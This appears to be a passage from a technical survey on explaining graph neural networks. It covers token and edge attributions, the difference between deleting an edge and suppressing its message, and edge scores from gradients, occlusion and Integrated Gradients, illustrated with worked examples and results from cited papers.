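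A different attribution method would not distinguish the two networks. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and occlusion all give the scores in the table. The networks compute the same function of the features on this graph, so any method that depends only on how the output responds to the features must score them alike. Schlichtkrull and colleagues consider this property, called implementation invariance, an advantage in an explanation method. More test examples would not distinguish the networks either if every node in those examples has three neighbours.

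### Unequal degrees leave a trace

The two models' scores differ on a star graph, where nodes 1, 2 and 3 are each connected only to node 4. Model A's scores are now 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 4.0, while model B's are still 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each of model A's scores by the token's feature gives 0.4 for the nodes of degree 1 and 1.0 for the node of degree 3. Since this ratio equals $w_1+w_2d_i$, the two values give $w_2=0.3$ and $w_1=0.1$.

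That calculation works only if we already know that the network is linear. For example, a model C could ignore the graph, multiply features of up to about 3 by 0.4, leave features near 4 unchanged, and add up the results. Its token scores on the star would be exactly the same as model A's. Changing the edges while keeping the features fixed can distinguish the two models.

| Graph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
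|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes linked | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0 |
| Star around node 4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0 |
| Star around node 1 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0 |
| Ring | 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 4.0 |

For any network, we can't prove from token scores on a single graph that the model uses edges. If we hard-code that graph into the network, we get a function of the features alone that has the same token scores on that graph. If the scores change when the same features come with different edges, the model does use the graph, because nothing else has changed.

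Unchanged scores are weaker evidence, because the rewiring may not have changed the aspect of the graph that the model depends on. Four nodes can form three different rings, and model A gives each token the same score in all three because each node still has two neighbours. Isolating a node often reveals more. If node 4 loses all its edges in the fully linked graph, its score in model A drops from 4 to 0.4. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use isolated nodes in a proof to show that a network has not learned to ignore its graph. But more drastic changes also make the new graph less like those in the training data.

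Comparing scores with degrees across a dataset cannot replace rewiring, because a node's degree can depend on its type. In an alkane, every carbon atom has four neighbours and every hydrogen atom has one. Molar mass depends only on the atoms, so a network that predicts it perfectly without using any bonds should give carbon a score of about 12 and hydrogen about 1. The scores then rise with degree even though the network ignores the bonds. Text has the same problem, since articles mostly have one neighbour in a dependency tree and verbs tend to have several.

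### When the label depends on which words are linked

Model A responds only to how many neighbours each node has, but in language it often matters which words belong together. "A dull film with a brilliant ending" and "a brilliant film with a dull ending" contain the same words but give different verdicts on the film. Suppose a network uses the four content words as nodes and links each adjective to its noun. It assigns −1 to "dull", +1 to "brilliant", 3 to "film" and 1 to "ending", multiplies the values of each linked pair, and adds the products. The output is −3 + 1 = −2 for the first review and 3 − 1 = 2 for the second.

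Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline divides each product equally between its two words:

| Word | "dull film", "brilliant ending" | "brilliant film", "dull ending" |
|---|---|---|
| dull | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| brilliant | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| film | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| ending | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Someone who saw only the first review might conclude that the network treats "film" as a negative word. A classifier that ignored the graph and used these four scores as fixed word weights would produce the same attribution and the same output. The second review rules this out, because "film" has the same features and the same degree but the opposite sign. In this case the degrees explain nothing, as every word has exactly one neighbour. Edge scores would give the reason directly, with −3 for "dull–film" and +1 for "brilliant–ending" in the first review. (Interaction scores for pairs of words would also show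 that "dull" and "film" act together.)

This comparison works because the word vectors are the same in both reviews. A pretrained encoder would probably give "film" a different starting vector in each, so the sign could change even if the edges had no effect. One would then need to combine the vectors from one review with each set of edges in turn and compare the scores.

The nodes may contain no evidence for the answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a test task on star graphs with coloured edges, where the network has to decide whether edges of one colour outnumber edges of another. The node features are irrelevant to this task, so node scores can at best point to the leaves whose edges have the right colour.

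### Which words inside a node

In rumour detection, by contrast, the complaint is that graph explanations are too coarse. The network judges whether a social media post is a rumour from the discussion that follows it, in which every node is a post and every edge is a reply. A score for a node or an edge picks out a post or a reply, but a fact-checker also needs to know which words in it mattered. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) proposes a method called CT-LRP for scoring individual tokens.

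It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output for one class and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ receives a share of the relevance $r_k$ of every unit $k$ that it feeds into, in proportion to its contribution:

$$r_j=\sum_k\frac{a_jw_{jk}}{\epsilon+\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,r_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After passing back through the classifier and the graph layers, the relevance arrives at the feature vectors of the posts. In the main experiments, each of these is the mean of the post's token vectors, which come from BERT, a pretrained language model. The same rule then divides the relevance of post $v$ in dimension $d$ among its $|T_v|$ tokens:

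$$r_{t,d}=\frac{x_{t,d}/|T_v|}{\epsilon+x_{v,d}}\,r_{v,d}$$

If a post has two tokens with values 1 and 3 in some dimension, the post's value there is their mean, 2, and a relevance of 4 splits into 1 and 3. A token's score is the sum of its shares over all dimensions. Chin and Lee print this formula without the division by $|T_v|$. As printed, it would make the scores in a 20-token post add up to 20 times the post's relevance, which would favour long posts.

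The contrastive step deals with words that support several classes. CT-LRP computes token scores for every class and drops tokens that don't support the predicted one. When a token has a positive score for both the predicted class and another class, the method removes its vector from the post and runs the network again. It keeps the token only if the removal lowers the predicted class's output more than any other class's output. Chin and Lee call the method efficient because it takes one backward pass per class, but this step adds a forward pass for every shared token.

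The tests used three networks (two based on graph convolution and one on graph attention) and three datasets. Fidelity here is the share of examples whose predicted class changes when the highest-scoring elements are removed, averaged over several limits on how much to remove. The elements are tokens for the two token-level methods and whole posts for the others.

| Dataset and network | CT-LRP | LRP, tokens | LRP, posts | Grad-CAM, posts |
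|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BiGCN | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Twitter, EBGCN | 0.674 | 0.380 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Twitter, ClaHi-GAT | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.038 | 0.120 |
| Weibo, BiGCN | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| Weibo, EBGCN | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Weibo, ClaHi-GAT | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| PHEME, BiGCN | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| PHEME, EBGCN | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
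| PHEME, ClaHi-GAT | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Grad-CAM is an older method that weights the last layer's activations by their gradients. Tokens have a large advantage over posts in every row. Chin and Lee suggest that deleting a whole post removes evidence for all classes more evenly, so the winning class tends to stay ahead. However, the results for tokens and posts are not fully comparable, because removing 20% of the tokens is a different intervention from removing 20% of the posts.

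The case for the contrastive step is weaker. Chin and Lee report an average improvement of 25.77% over plain token-level LRP, but most of this comes from EBGCN on Twitter and BiGCN on PHEME. The other seven rows average about 5%, with one tie and one loss. On PHEME, the networks' predictions are correct only about 42% of the time, so many of the explanations there are for wrong predictions.

None of these tests measures whether the network uses the replies. They delete only words or posts, so a network that ignored every reply could reach the same fidelity. CT-LRP holds the graph fixed, and Chin and Lee acknowledge that it takes the graph's influence into account only implicitly. They leave scores for edges and subgraphs to future work. However, LRP does calculate how much relevance crosses the edges. If we apply it to model A on the fully linked graph, token 4 receives 0.4 through its own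 node and 1.2 through each of its three neighbours. The method then adds these up to 4.0, so the final score doesn't show how much crossed the edges.

### Transformers with a token for every edge

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners*, introduced TokenGT, one of the graph transformers in which token attributions include scores for edges. It is a standard transformer with two kinds of input token:

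$$\text{node }v:\ [X_v,\,P_v,\,P_v,\,E^{\mathcal V}]\qquad\text{edge }(u,v):\ [X_{uv},\,P_u,\,P_v,\,E^{\mathcal E}]$$

$X$ holds the features, such as the type of a bond, and $E$ marks the token as a node or an edge. $P_v$ is an identifier for node $v$. The identifiers have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, so the dot product of $[P_u,P_v]$ and $[P_k,P_k]$ is 1 if node $k$ is an end of edge $(u,v)$ and 0 otherwise. Attention can use this to find the edges that meet at a node. It doesn't have to, because every token can attend to every other, and Kim and colleagues note that the model has to learn from data how to interpret the connections.

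The identifiers determine whether an edge token's score can be read as a score for the edge itself. If they are random, only the edge's own token contains the fact that $u$ and $v$ are linked, so deleting this token deletes the edge. Kim and colleagues also tried identifiers taken from the eigenvectors of the graph's normalised Laplacian, $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. These identifiers depend on the whole graph, so the node tokens still contain traces of an edge after its token is deleted, and some of the credit for edges goes to nodes. The Laplacian version performed better, but its edge scores are harder to interpret.

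Even with random identifiers, an edge token's score combines the contribution of the edge's features in $X_{uv}$, such as the bond type in a molecule, with that of the connection in $P_u$ and $P_v$. Gradient-based methods produce a number for each dimension, so one can add up the two parts separately. Each edge also has only one score, which doesn't show in which layer the model used the edge.

No published work seems to compare edge-token scores with the effect of removing the edges. The comparison would not be hard to make. One could remove each edge in turn, recompute the identifiers if they depend on the graph, and check whether removing the edges with the largest scores changes the output most.

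Other transformers have no edge tokens. In PPGT (*Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners*, 2025), every token is a node, and edges enter through positional encodings such as the shortest-path distance between two nodes. Removing one edge can change many of these distances. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) compares graph tokenizations based on adjacency, the Laplacian spectrum and random walks, and calls a tokenization lossless if it determines the graph up to a relabelling of the nodes. A lossless tokenization can still spread each edge over many tokens. For instance, if every token is a random walk, an edge may occur in several walks, each of which also contains other edges.

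### Language models that read a graph

A language model can also receive a graph as text. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained small five-layer transformers to find shortest paths. Each prompt listed the graph's edges as pairs of node tokens, such as "1 2|2 3|3 1|2 4", followed by a start node and an end node. They traced individual predictions through the layers with circuit tracing, which estimates how internal features contribute to one another and to the output. When a model had to find the path from 4 to 7 through 5, it combined the tokens of the edges 4–5 and 5–7 before it predicted 5. This merging occurred mostly in layers 1 and 2 for sparser graphs, with more of it in layer 3 for denser ones. Adding the attribution scores of an edge's two tokens is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the edge's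 importance, but it cannot show which edges the model combined.

A more serious problem is that the models also memorised edges. All training prompts showed parts of one large graph. With a 10-node graph, the models soon learned to find correct paths from the start and end nodes alone, without an edge list. They were slower to learn to keep to the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, they sometimes answered with edges that existed in the large graph but not in the prompt. An edge memorised from training has no token in the prompt, so token attributions cannot credit it. *GraphGhost* (2025) also traces a five-layer transformer on path finding, and it attributes the transformer's answers to associations between tokens rather than to an explicit model of the graph's logic.

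Graph-language models represent the graph as special vectors, called graph tokens, placed next to the text of the question. In LLaGA, each graph token stands for a node. The node to classify comes first, followed by its neighbours and their neighbours in a fixed tree-shaped order, with padding in the empty places. Edges have no tokens of their own and are represented by the positions of the nodes. TEA-GLM uses a GNN to compress a node's neighbourhood into five graph tokens, none of which corresponds to any one node or edge.

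Large internal activity on a graph token is a poor indicator of its importance. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for graph tokens with extreme values in a few hidden dimensions. In LLaGA, the two most extreme tokens were always padding. Removing them changed LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 88.4% to 88.0%, whereas removing two random tokens from outside the extreme group lowered it to 80.5% on average. With TEA-GLM on PubMed, another citation dataset, neither removal made much difference, so that model may not depend much on its graph tokens.

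Attention is similarly inconclusive. *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) finds that LLaGA and a related model, GraphGPT, give some attention to graph tokens in every layer it examined, and takes this as a sign that the models don't ignore them. But a model can attend to the nodes without using the links between them. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, tested this by disrupting the graph in LLaGA-style inputs to a seven-billion-parameter language model. They swapped whole sets of second-order nodes between neighbours, exchanged some of these nodes at random, shuffled first- and second-order nodes together, or introduced unrelated nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

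| Dataset | Intact | Sets swapped | Some exchanged | Orders shuffled | Unrelated nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| PubMed | 83.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 44.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

Swapping and exchanging second-order nodes keeps every node at its original distance from the centre. These changes had almost no effect on WikiCS and PubMed, while shuffling the orders lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy on these two datasets seems to depend on how far away a node is, but not on which neighbour it belongs to. Guan and colleagues conclude that language models fail to use connections effectively. Their results support this for WikiCS and PubMed, but accuracy drops five points on Amazon-Ratings as soon as the links change, and 18 points on Roman-Empire when the orders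 are shuffled. The last column is not evidence about links, because the change it reports also alters the features.

Results are similarly mixed when a model is trained without the graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) compares graph-language models with the same language models given only the node's text and a trainable prompt vector. With Llama 3 (8B), the text-only version scored within two points of the better graph-language model on three datasets and slightly higher on a fourth. It did much worse on the citation datasets Cora (28.7% against 86.7%) and CiteSeer (18.2% against 53.2%). Petkar and colleagues attribute these two gaps to the graph's structure. However, the graph encoder receives the nodes' features as well as the edges, so the gaps don't isolate what the edges contribute.

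When the graph behind a prompt is available, one can remove parts of it instead of scoring tokens. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from retrieved material, which in some systems is part of a knowledge graph. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes nodes, edges or partial paths from such a graph and observes how the output changes. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) does the same for nodes and edges and defines a component's importance as 1 minus the similarity between the original answer and the new one.

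Li and colleagues report a 14.81% better F1 score, which balances precision and recall, than a method that removes pieces of text. However, they treat the components whose wording resembles the answer as the correct explanation, so the result reflects plausibility more than faithfulness. They also divide all importance scores by the largest one for the same question. If at least one removal changes the answer, the top score is therefore always 1, and a model that hardly responds to its graph gets the same top score as one that depends on it. The undivided scores are a better measure of how much the model uses the graph.

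## Deciding what it means to remove an edge

Most edge scores compare a model's output with and without an edge, so anyone who computes one must first decide what removing the edge means. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes whatever depends on it, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that this choice arises both when scoring the edges and when testing the scores.

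### How the two operations differ

Di Mauro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a node that has three neighbours. The layer multiplies each incoming message by 1 divided by the number of neighbours, so every message has the coefficient 1/3. Removing two of the edges by structural deletion leaves the node with one neighbour, so the coefficient of the remaining message rises to 1. Removing them by message suppression keeps the neighbour count at three, so the coefficient stays at 1/3.

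With numbers for the messages, the two operations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edges:

| Two removed messages, surviving message | All edges | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 and 0, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the top row, the removed edges look irrelevant under structural deletion, but suppressing them cuts the value by two thirds. In the bottom row, they look irrelevant under suppression, but deleting them triples the value because they had been diluting the third message.

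The same thing happens in the GCN from the four-word example. Deleting the edge between "the" and "film" lowers the degree of "film" and raises its weight on "liked" from 0.33 to 0.41. Suppressing the message from "the" leaves that weight at 0.33.

With attention, the difference depends on whether one removes the edge before or after the softmax, the step that makes a node's weights add up to 1. Suppose three neighbours have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting the largest weight to zero after the softmax leaves 0.3 and 0.2, while excluding that neighbour before the softmax gives 0.6 and 0.4. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) notes that, for attention masks in general, the two versions differ only by a renormalisation factor. To exclude a neighbour before the softmax, one sets its attention score to minus infinity. Multiplying the score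 by zero would still leave the neighbour with a positive weight, because $e^0=1$.

### When they agree

Di Mauro and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee the same output:

1. The aggregation absorbs zeros, meaning that an extra message of zero never changes the result. A sum has this property. A mean doesn't, because the zero still counts in the denominator.
2. The coefficients on the surviving messages don't depend on which other edges exist. This holds for GIN, where every coefficient is 1, but not for degree normalisation or attention.

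The proof goes layer by layer. Neither operation changes the initial node features, so both runs start from the same vectors and compute the same first-layer messages along the remaining edges. Structural deletion omits the removed edges' messages, while suppression replaces them with zeros, which make no difference by condition 1. By condition 2, the remaining messages have the same coefficients in both runs. Every node therefore gets the same new vector in both runs, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The final predictions are also the same, provided they depend only on the last layer's node vectors.

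If a layer uses a sum but its coefficients change, the gap at node $v$ after the first layer is

$$\Delta_v=\sum_{u\ \text{surviving}}\big(c'_{uv}-c_{uv}\big)\,m_{u\to v}$$

where $c$ is the coefficient before the deletion and $c'$ the one after it. In the one-node example this is (1 − 1/3) × 3 = 2. The removed messages don't appear in the formula at all. A large change in the coefficients doesn't always mean a large gap, since positive and negative messages can cancel.

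To confirm that violations matter, Di Mauro and colleagues tested untrained networks on a small irregular graph, removing every possible set of edges and recording the largest difference in a logit, the score for a class before it is converted into a probability. GATv2 is a revised GAT, and GraphSAGE is an architecture that can aggregate by sum or by mean.

| Network | Absorbs zeros | Fixed coefficients | Largest logit gap |
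|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The weights are random, so the sizes say little about which architecture is worst affected in practice.

### What existing tools do

PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, suppresses messages by default. *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* multiplies messages the layer has already computed by the edge mask, and keeps the mask value at 1 for self-connections. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* implements the library's deletion test by running the model with each mask value subtracted from 1, so an edge with a score of 0.7 still passes 30% of its message.

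*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) uses structural deletion. It looks for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the predicted class, and recomputes the degrees after each deletion. It keeps self-connections so that a node always keeps its own vector. On three synthetic datasets, it needed fewer than three deletions on average.

A recent explainer for anomaly detection, *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026), takes its degrees from the unmasked graph so that setting all mask values to 1 reproduces the model's original output exactly. This is a weak reason to prefer suppression, because recomputing the degrees would give the same guarantee: a mask of ones leaves them unchanged.

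Passing the scores to a layer as edge weights can be a third operation. *GInX-Eval* (2023) describes how a GAT layer adds the edge's weight to its attention coefficient, while GINE, a version of GIN that accepts edge features, adds a transformed weight to the neighbour's vector. In both layers, an edge with weight zero can still deliver a message.

### How much the choice matters in trained models

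Di Mauro and colleagues tested this on nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

They ranked the edges of each graph twice using edge Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the change in output while gradually switching the edges on. For the structural ranking, the switch acts before the layer computes degrees or attention, and for the message ranking, it acts on the finished message. They then removed the top 10% to 50% of edges in each ranking, using both operations, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in the predicted class's logit.

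The table shows five of the eleven GCN and GATv2 combinations. The interaction is the sum of the two leads. It is positive if the structural ranking does better, relative to the message ranking, under structural deletion than under suppression.

| Dataset and network | Structural ranking's lead under deletion | Message ranking's lead under suppression | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
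| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

Ten of the eleven combinations had a clearly positive interaction, and in nine, each ranking did better under its own operation. On Synth-Dist, the message ranking had the larger area under both operations. On BA-2Motifs, the interaction was not distinguishable from zero, and it changed from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four. In the GIN models, which served as controls, the two operations never differed by more than 0.00001.

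Part of this advantage is built in, because the scores in each ranking add up to the change produced by switching off all the edges in that ranking's own way. It is still a serious problem in practice, because a benchmark that removes edges in only one way can favour attributions computed the same way.

The evidence from GNNExplainer, which learns an edge mask by optimisation, is weaker. Each mask did better under its own operation in only four of the eleven combinations. When Di Mauro and colleagues held one ranking fixed and changed only the test, the ranking's area differed clearly in seven combinations, larger under suppression in five and smaller in two. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, and a pilot with up to 1,600 training steps didn't establish that the rankings converge, so it is hard to tell how much of the weaker pattern is noise.

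Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either operation correct in general. Deletion can create implausible molecules, and suppression can produce internal states that never occurred in training. They caution that a larger area for one operation shows only that the output is sensitive to that operation. All the tasks are graph classification, and the three GATv2 combinations are molecular. The team added datasets and settled on the logit after discarding an earlier run, but before seeing the final comparison.

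Their version of structural deletion is also limited because it leaves the node features unchanged. For Reddit-Binary, a dataset of online discussions, they used node degrees as features, so a deleted edge still counts toward the features of the two nodes it joined.

### One direction or both

Message passing treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and a method can score and remove them separately. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) treats the two directions separately, whereas Lucic and colleagues always delete both. *Illuminati* (2023), an explainer for cybersecurity models, learns a mask value for each direction and merges the two values with a function the user chooses.

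For a chemical bond, removing both directions makes more sense, because a molecule can't have a bond in only one direction. Removing one direction at a time is useful for tracing information. In a one-layer network that makes its prediction at "the", the message from "film" to "the" can affect the prediction, but the reverse message cannot. Replies and citations have a direction, but many models add reverse edges so that information can flow both ways. Removing the relation from such a model requires removing the reverse edge too.

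Adding the two scores preserves the total for Integrated Gradients, but it can hide opposing effects. Scores of 2 and −2 add up to 0 even though both messages matter. When Di Mauro and colleagues merged the two directions, the interaction on BA-2Motifs went from −0.263 to 0.332, and all eleven combinations showed the matched advantage.

### One layer or all

Structural deletion normally affects every layer, because the layers share one graph. Message suppression can be limited to a single layer, although PyTorch Geometric's helper function in Debian's *utils.py* applies the same mask to every layer.

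Scoring each edge separately in every layer can reveal layer-specific use that a single score per edge would hide. In the question-answering network that Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed, their method kept coreference and complement edges only in the first of three layers, while edges between mentions in the same document remained in every layer.

The effects of removing an edge from each layer don't generally add up to the effect of removing it from every layer. Suppose a linear two-layer network has a walk from "film" to "liked" and back that contributes 1 to the output. Removing the edge from either layer lowers the output by 1, and removing it from both also lowers the output by 1, not 2. Within a single layer of a linear network, the effects do add up exactly, as He and colleagues prove.

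Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) say in *FlowX* that an edge in one layer is also the smallest part of the computation you can remove on its own. Removing it blocks every walk that uses it at that step. They give the example of a traffic jam at a junction with important roads leading in and out. Scores for the roads don't show where the cars from a particular road went next, which an engineer would need to know to plan an overpass.

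### What replaces the message

Suppressing an edge replaces its message with zero, which can itself affect the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for an internal component. The usual alternatives are the component's average over a set of reference inputs and its value on a different input.

The value that replaces an edge's message changes what the score measures. If a node adds up the messages 9, 10 and 11, setting the last one to zero lowers the sum by 11, while replacing it with the average message, 10, lowers the sum by 1. Using zero measures the effect of having this neighbour at all, and using the average measures only the effect of how its message differs from the average.

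*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another replacement, the constant that harms the model's performance least. By construction, it does no more damage than zero, the average or a value from another input, so any remaining effect is less likely to come from a misleading replacement. The method was tested on language models, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues do something similar for graphs by learning a replacement message, because some edges may matter only for normalisation. Structural deletion needs no replacement, but it changes the normalisation coefficients.

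### Logit, margin or probability

Removing an edge can change the logit of the predicted class without changing its probability. If two classes have logits of 4 and 1 and the removal lowers both by 2, the probability of the first class stays at 95%. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) adds the same term to every logit of an image classifier, which strongly distorts the attributions based on logits but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

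Logits can also give credit to evidence that supports several classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that using the probability in Grad-CAM subtracts the evidence for the other classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that if logits are treated as the intended output, the training loss should, for consistency, also be written in terms of logits.

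The drawback of probabilities is that they hardly move when the model is very confident. With logits of 10 and 0, a removal that lowers the 10 to 6 changes the probability only from 99.995% to 99.75%. The margin avoids both problems:

$$\text{margin}_c=z_c-\log\sum_{k\neq c}e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the margin, and in this example the margin falls by the full 4. The margin is the best default for most questions about why a model chose one class over the others, although a reader may find a probability easier to interpret.

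PyTorch Geometric's deletion test checks only whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a drop in the predicted class's probability from 95% to 55% therefore counts as no effect. Whichever output one measures, the scores before and after the removal should both be for the originally predicted class, because the removal may change which class the model predicts.

### Matching the removal to the question

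| Question | How to remove the edge | Output to read |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change if this relation did not exist? | Structural deletion, both directions, all layers | Predicted class and margin |
| Did this message carry the evidence? | Suppression, one direction, one layer | Margin |
| Does this neighbour's content matter, or only its presence? | Suppression with zero, then with an average message | Margin |
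| At which step does the model use the link? | Suppression in each layer in turn | Margin |

To answer the question about whether a relation exists, one should also recompute any node features or positional encodings that depend on the graph. In a text model, word vectors from a pretrained encoder stay the same if the encoder never received the graph.

If the question doesn't determine which operation to use, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the operation, the output, the target class, and whether one or both directions of the edge were removed. For a GIN with sum aggregation, one run is enough as long as the node features don't depend on the edges.

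## Scoring edges and paths from gradients and relevance

Choosing between structural deletion and message suppression defines what it means for an edge to be missing, but there are several ways to turn that definition into a score. The simplest methods multiply each edge's message by a number $\omega_e$, called a gate, which leaves the message unchanged at 1 and suppresses it at 0.

### Edge gradients, edge occlusion and Integrated Gradients

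Write $f(\omega)$ for the output at a given setting of the gates. The edge gradient is the slope at the original graph, edge occlusion is the change when one gate closes, and edge Integrated Gradients averages the slope while all the gates open together:

$$G_e=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_e}\Big|_{\omega=1},\qquad O_e=f(1)-f(1\text{ with }\omega_e=0),\qquad I_e=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_e}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

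One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all edges, whereas occlusion takes an extra forward pass for each edge. Integrated Gradients sets every gate to the same value $\alpha$, computes the gradients, repeats this for evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and averages the results. The scores then add up to the difference between the output with all messages and the output with none.

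The three scores can differ even for a single node with two incoming messages. Suppose the node adds its messages to get $s$, and the network clips $s$ to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLU units: $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$.

| Messages | Sum | Output | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.3 |
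| 2 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 3 and −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

In the middle row, the output has saturated, so small changes to the gates don't affect it and both gradients are zero. But removing the larger message would lower the output to 0.5. As the gates open together, the slopes are 2 and 0.5 until the sum reaches 1 at $\alpha=0.4$, and integrating them up to that point gives 0.8 and 0.2.

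In the bottom row the sum is negative along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients is also zero. Only occlusion shows that the message of −4 is holding the output down. But occlusion fails when either of two messages would be enough to produce the output on its own. With two messages of 1, it gives both a score of 0, while Integrated Gradients gives each 0.5. A zero from any of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores an edge, so computing both occlusion and Integrated Gradients is worthwhile.

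Axioms don't settle the choice. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, a cost-sharing method from economics, and argue that it is the only method of its type that treats symmetric inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these axioms and still gives the zeros in the bottom row, so none of them rules out such zeros.

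### Making the integral exact

*A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network to remove the error from replacing the integral with a sum. Its network, PolyGIN, aggregates like a GIN but replaces ReLU with $z+\theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and normalisation with a learned scaling. This makes the output a polynomial in the node features.

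Each block of layers at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ blocks the degree is at most $2^L$ and the slope along the path has degree at most $2^L-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly by evaluating them at $m$ chosen points, so $m=2^{L-1}$ points are enough. With one block, the slope is a straight line and its average is its value at the midpoint. With the four blocks that Feng and colleagues used, eight points reduced the error to the computer's rounding error.

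The restriction rules out ReLU, batch normalisation and the softmax in attention, and the guarantee covers logits but not probabilities. The number of points also doubles with every block, so ten blocks need 512. The loss of accuracy is small:

| Dataset | GIN accuracy | PolyGIN accuracy | GIN epochs | PolyGIN epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 97.29% | 96.43% | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| BBBP | 89.90% | 89.85% | 500 | 1,000 |
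| BACE | 83.62% | 84.34% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graph-SST2 | 90.95% | 90.23% | 20 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | 81.78% | 80.98% | 100 | 800 |

PolyGIN needed more epochs (passes through the training data) on three of the five datasets, although the learning rates also differed on two of those three.

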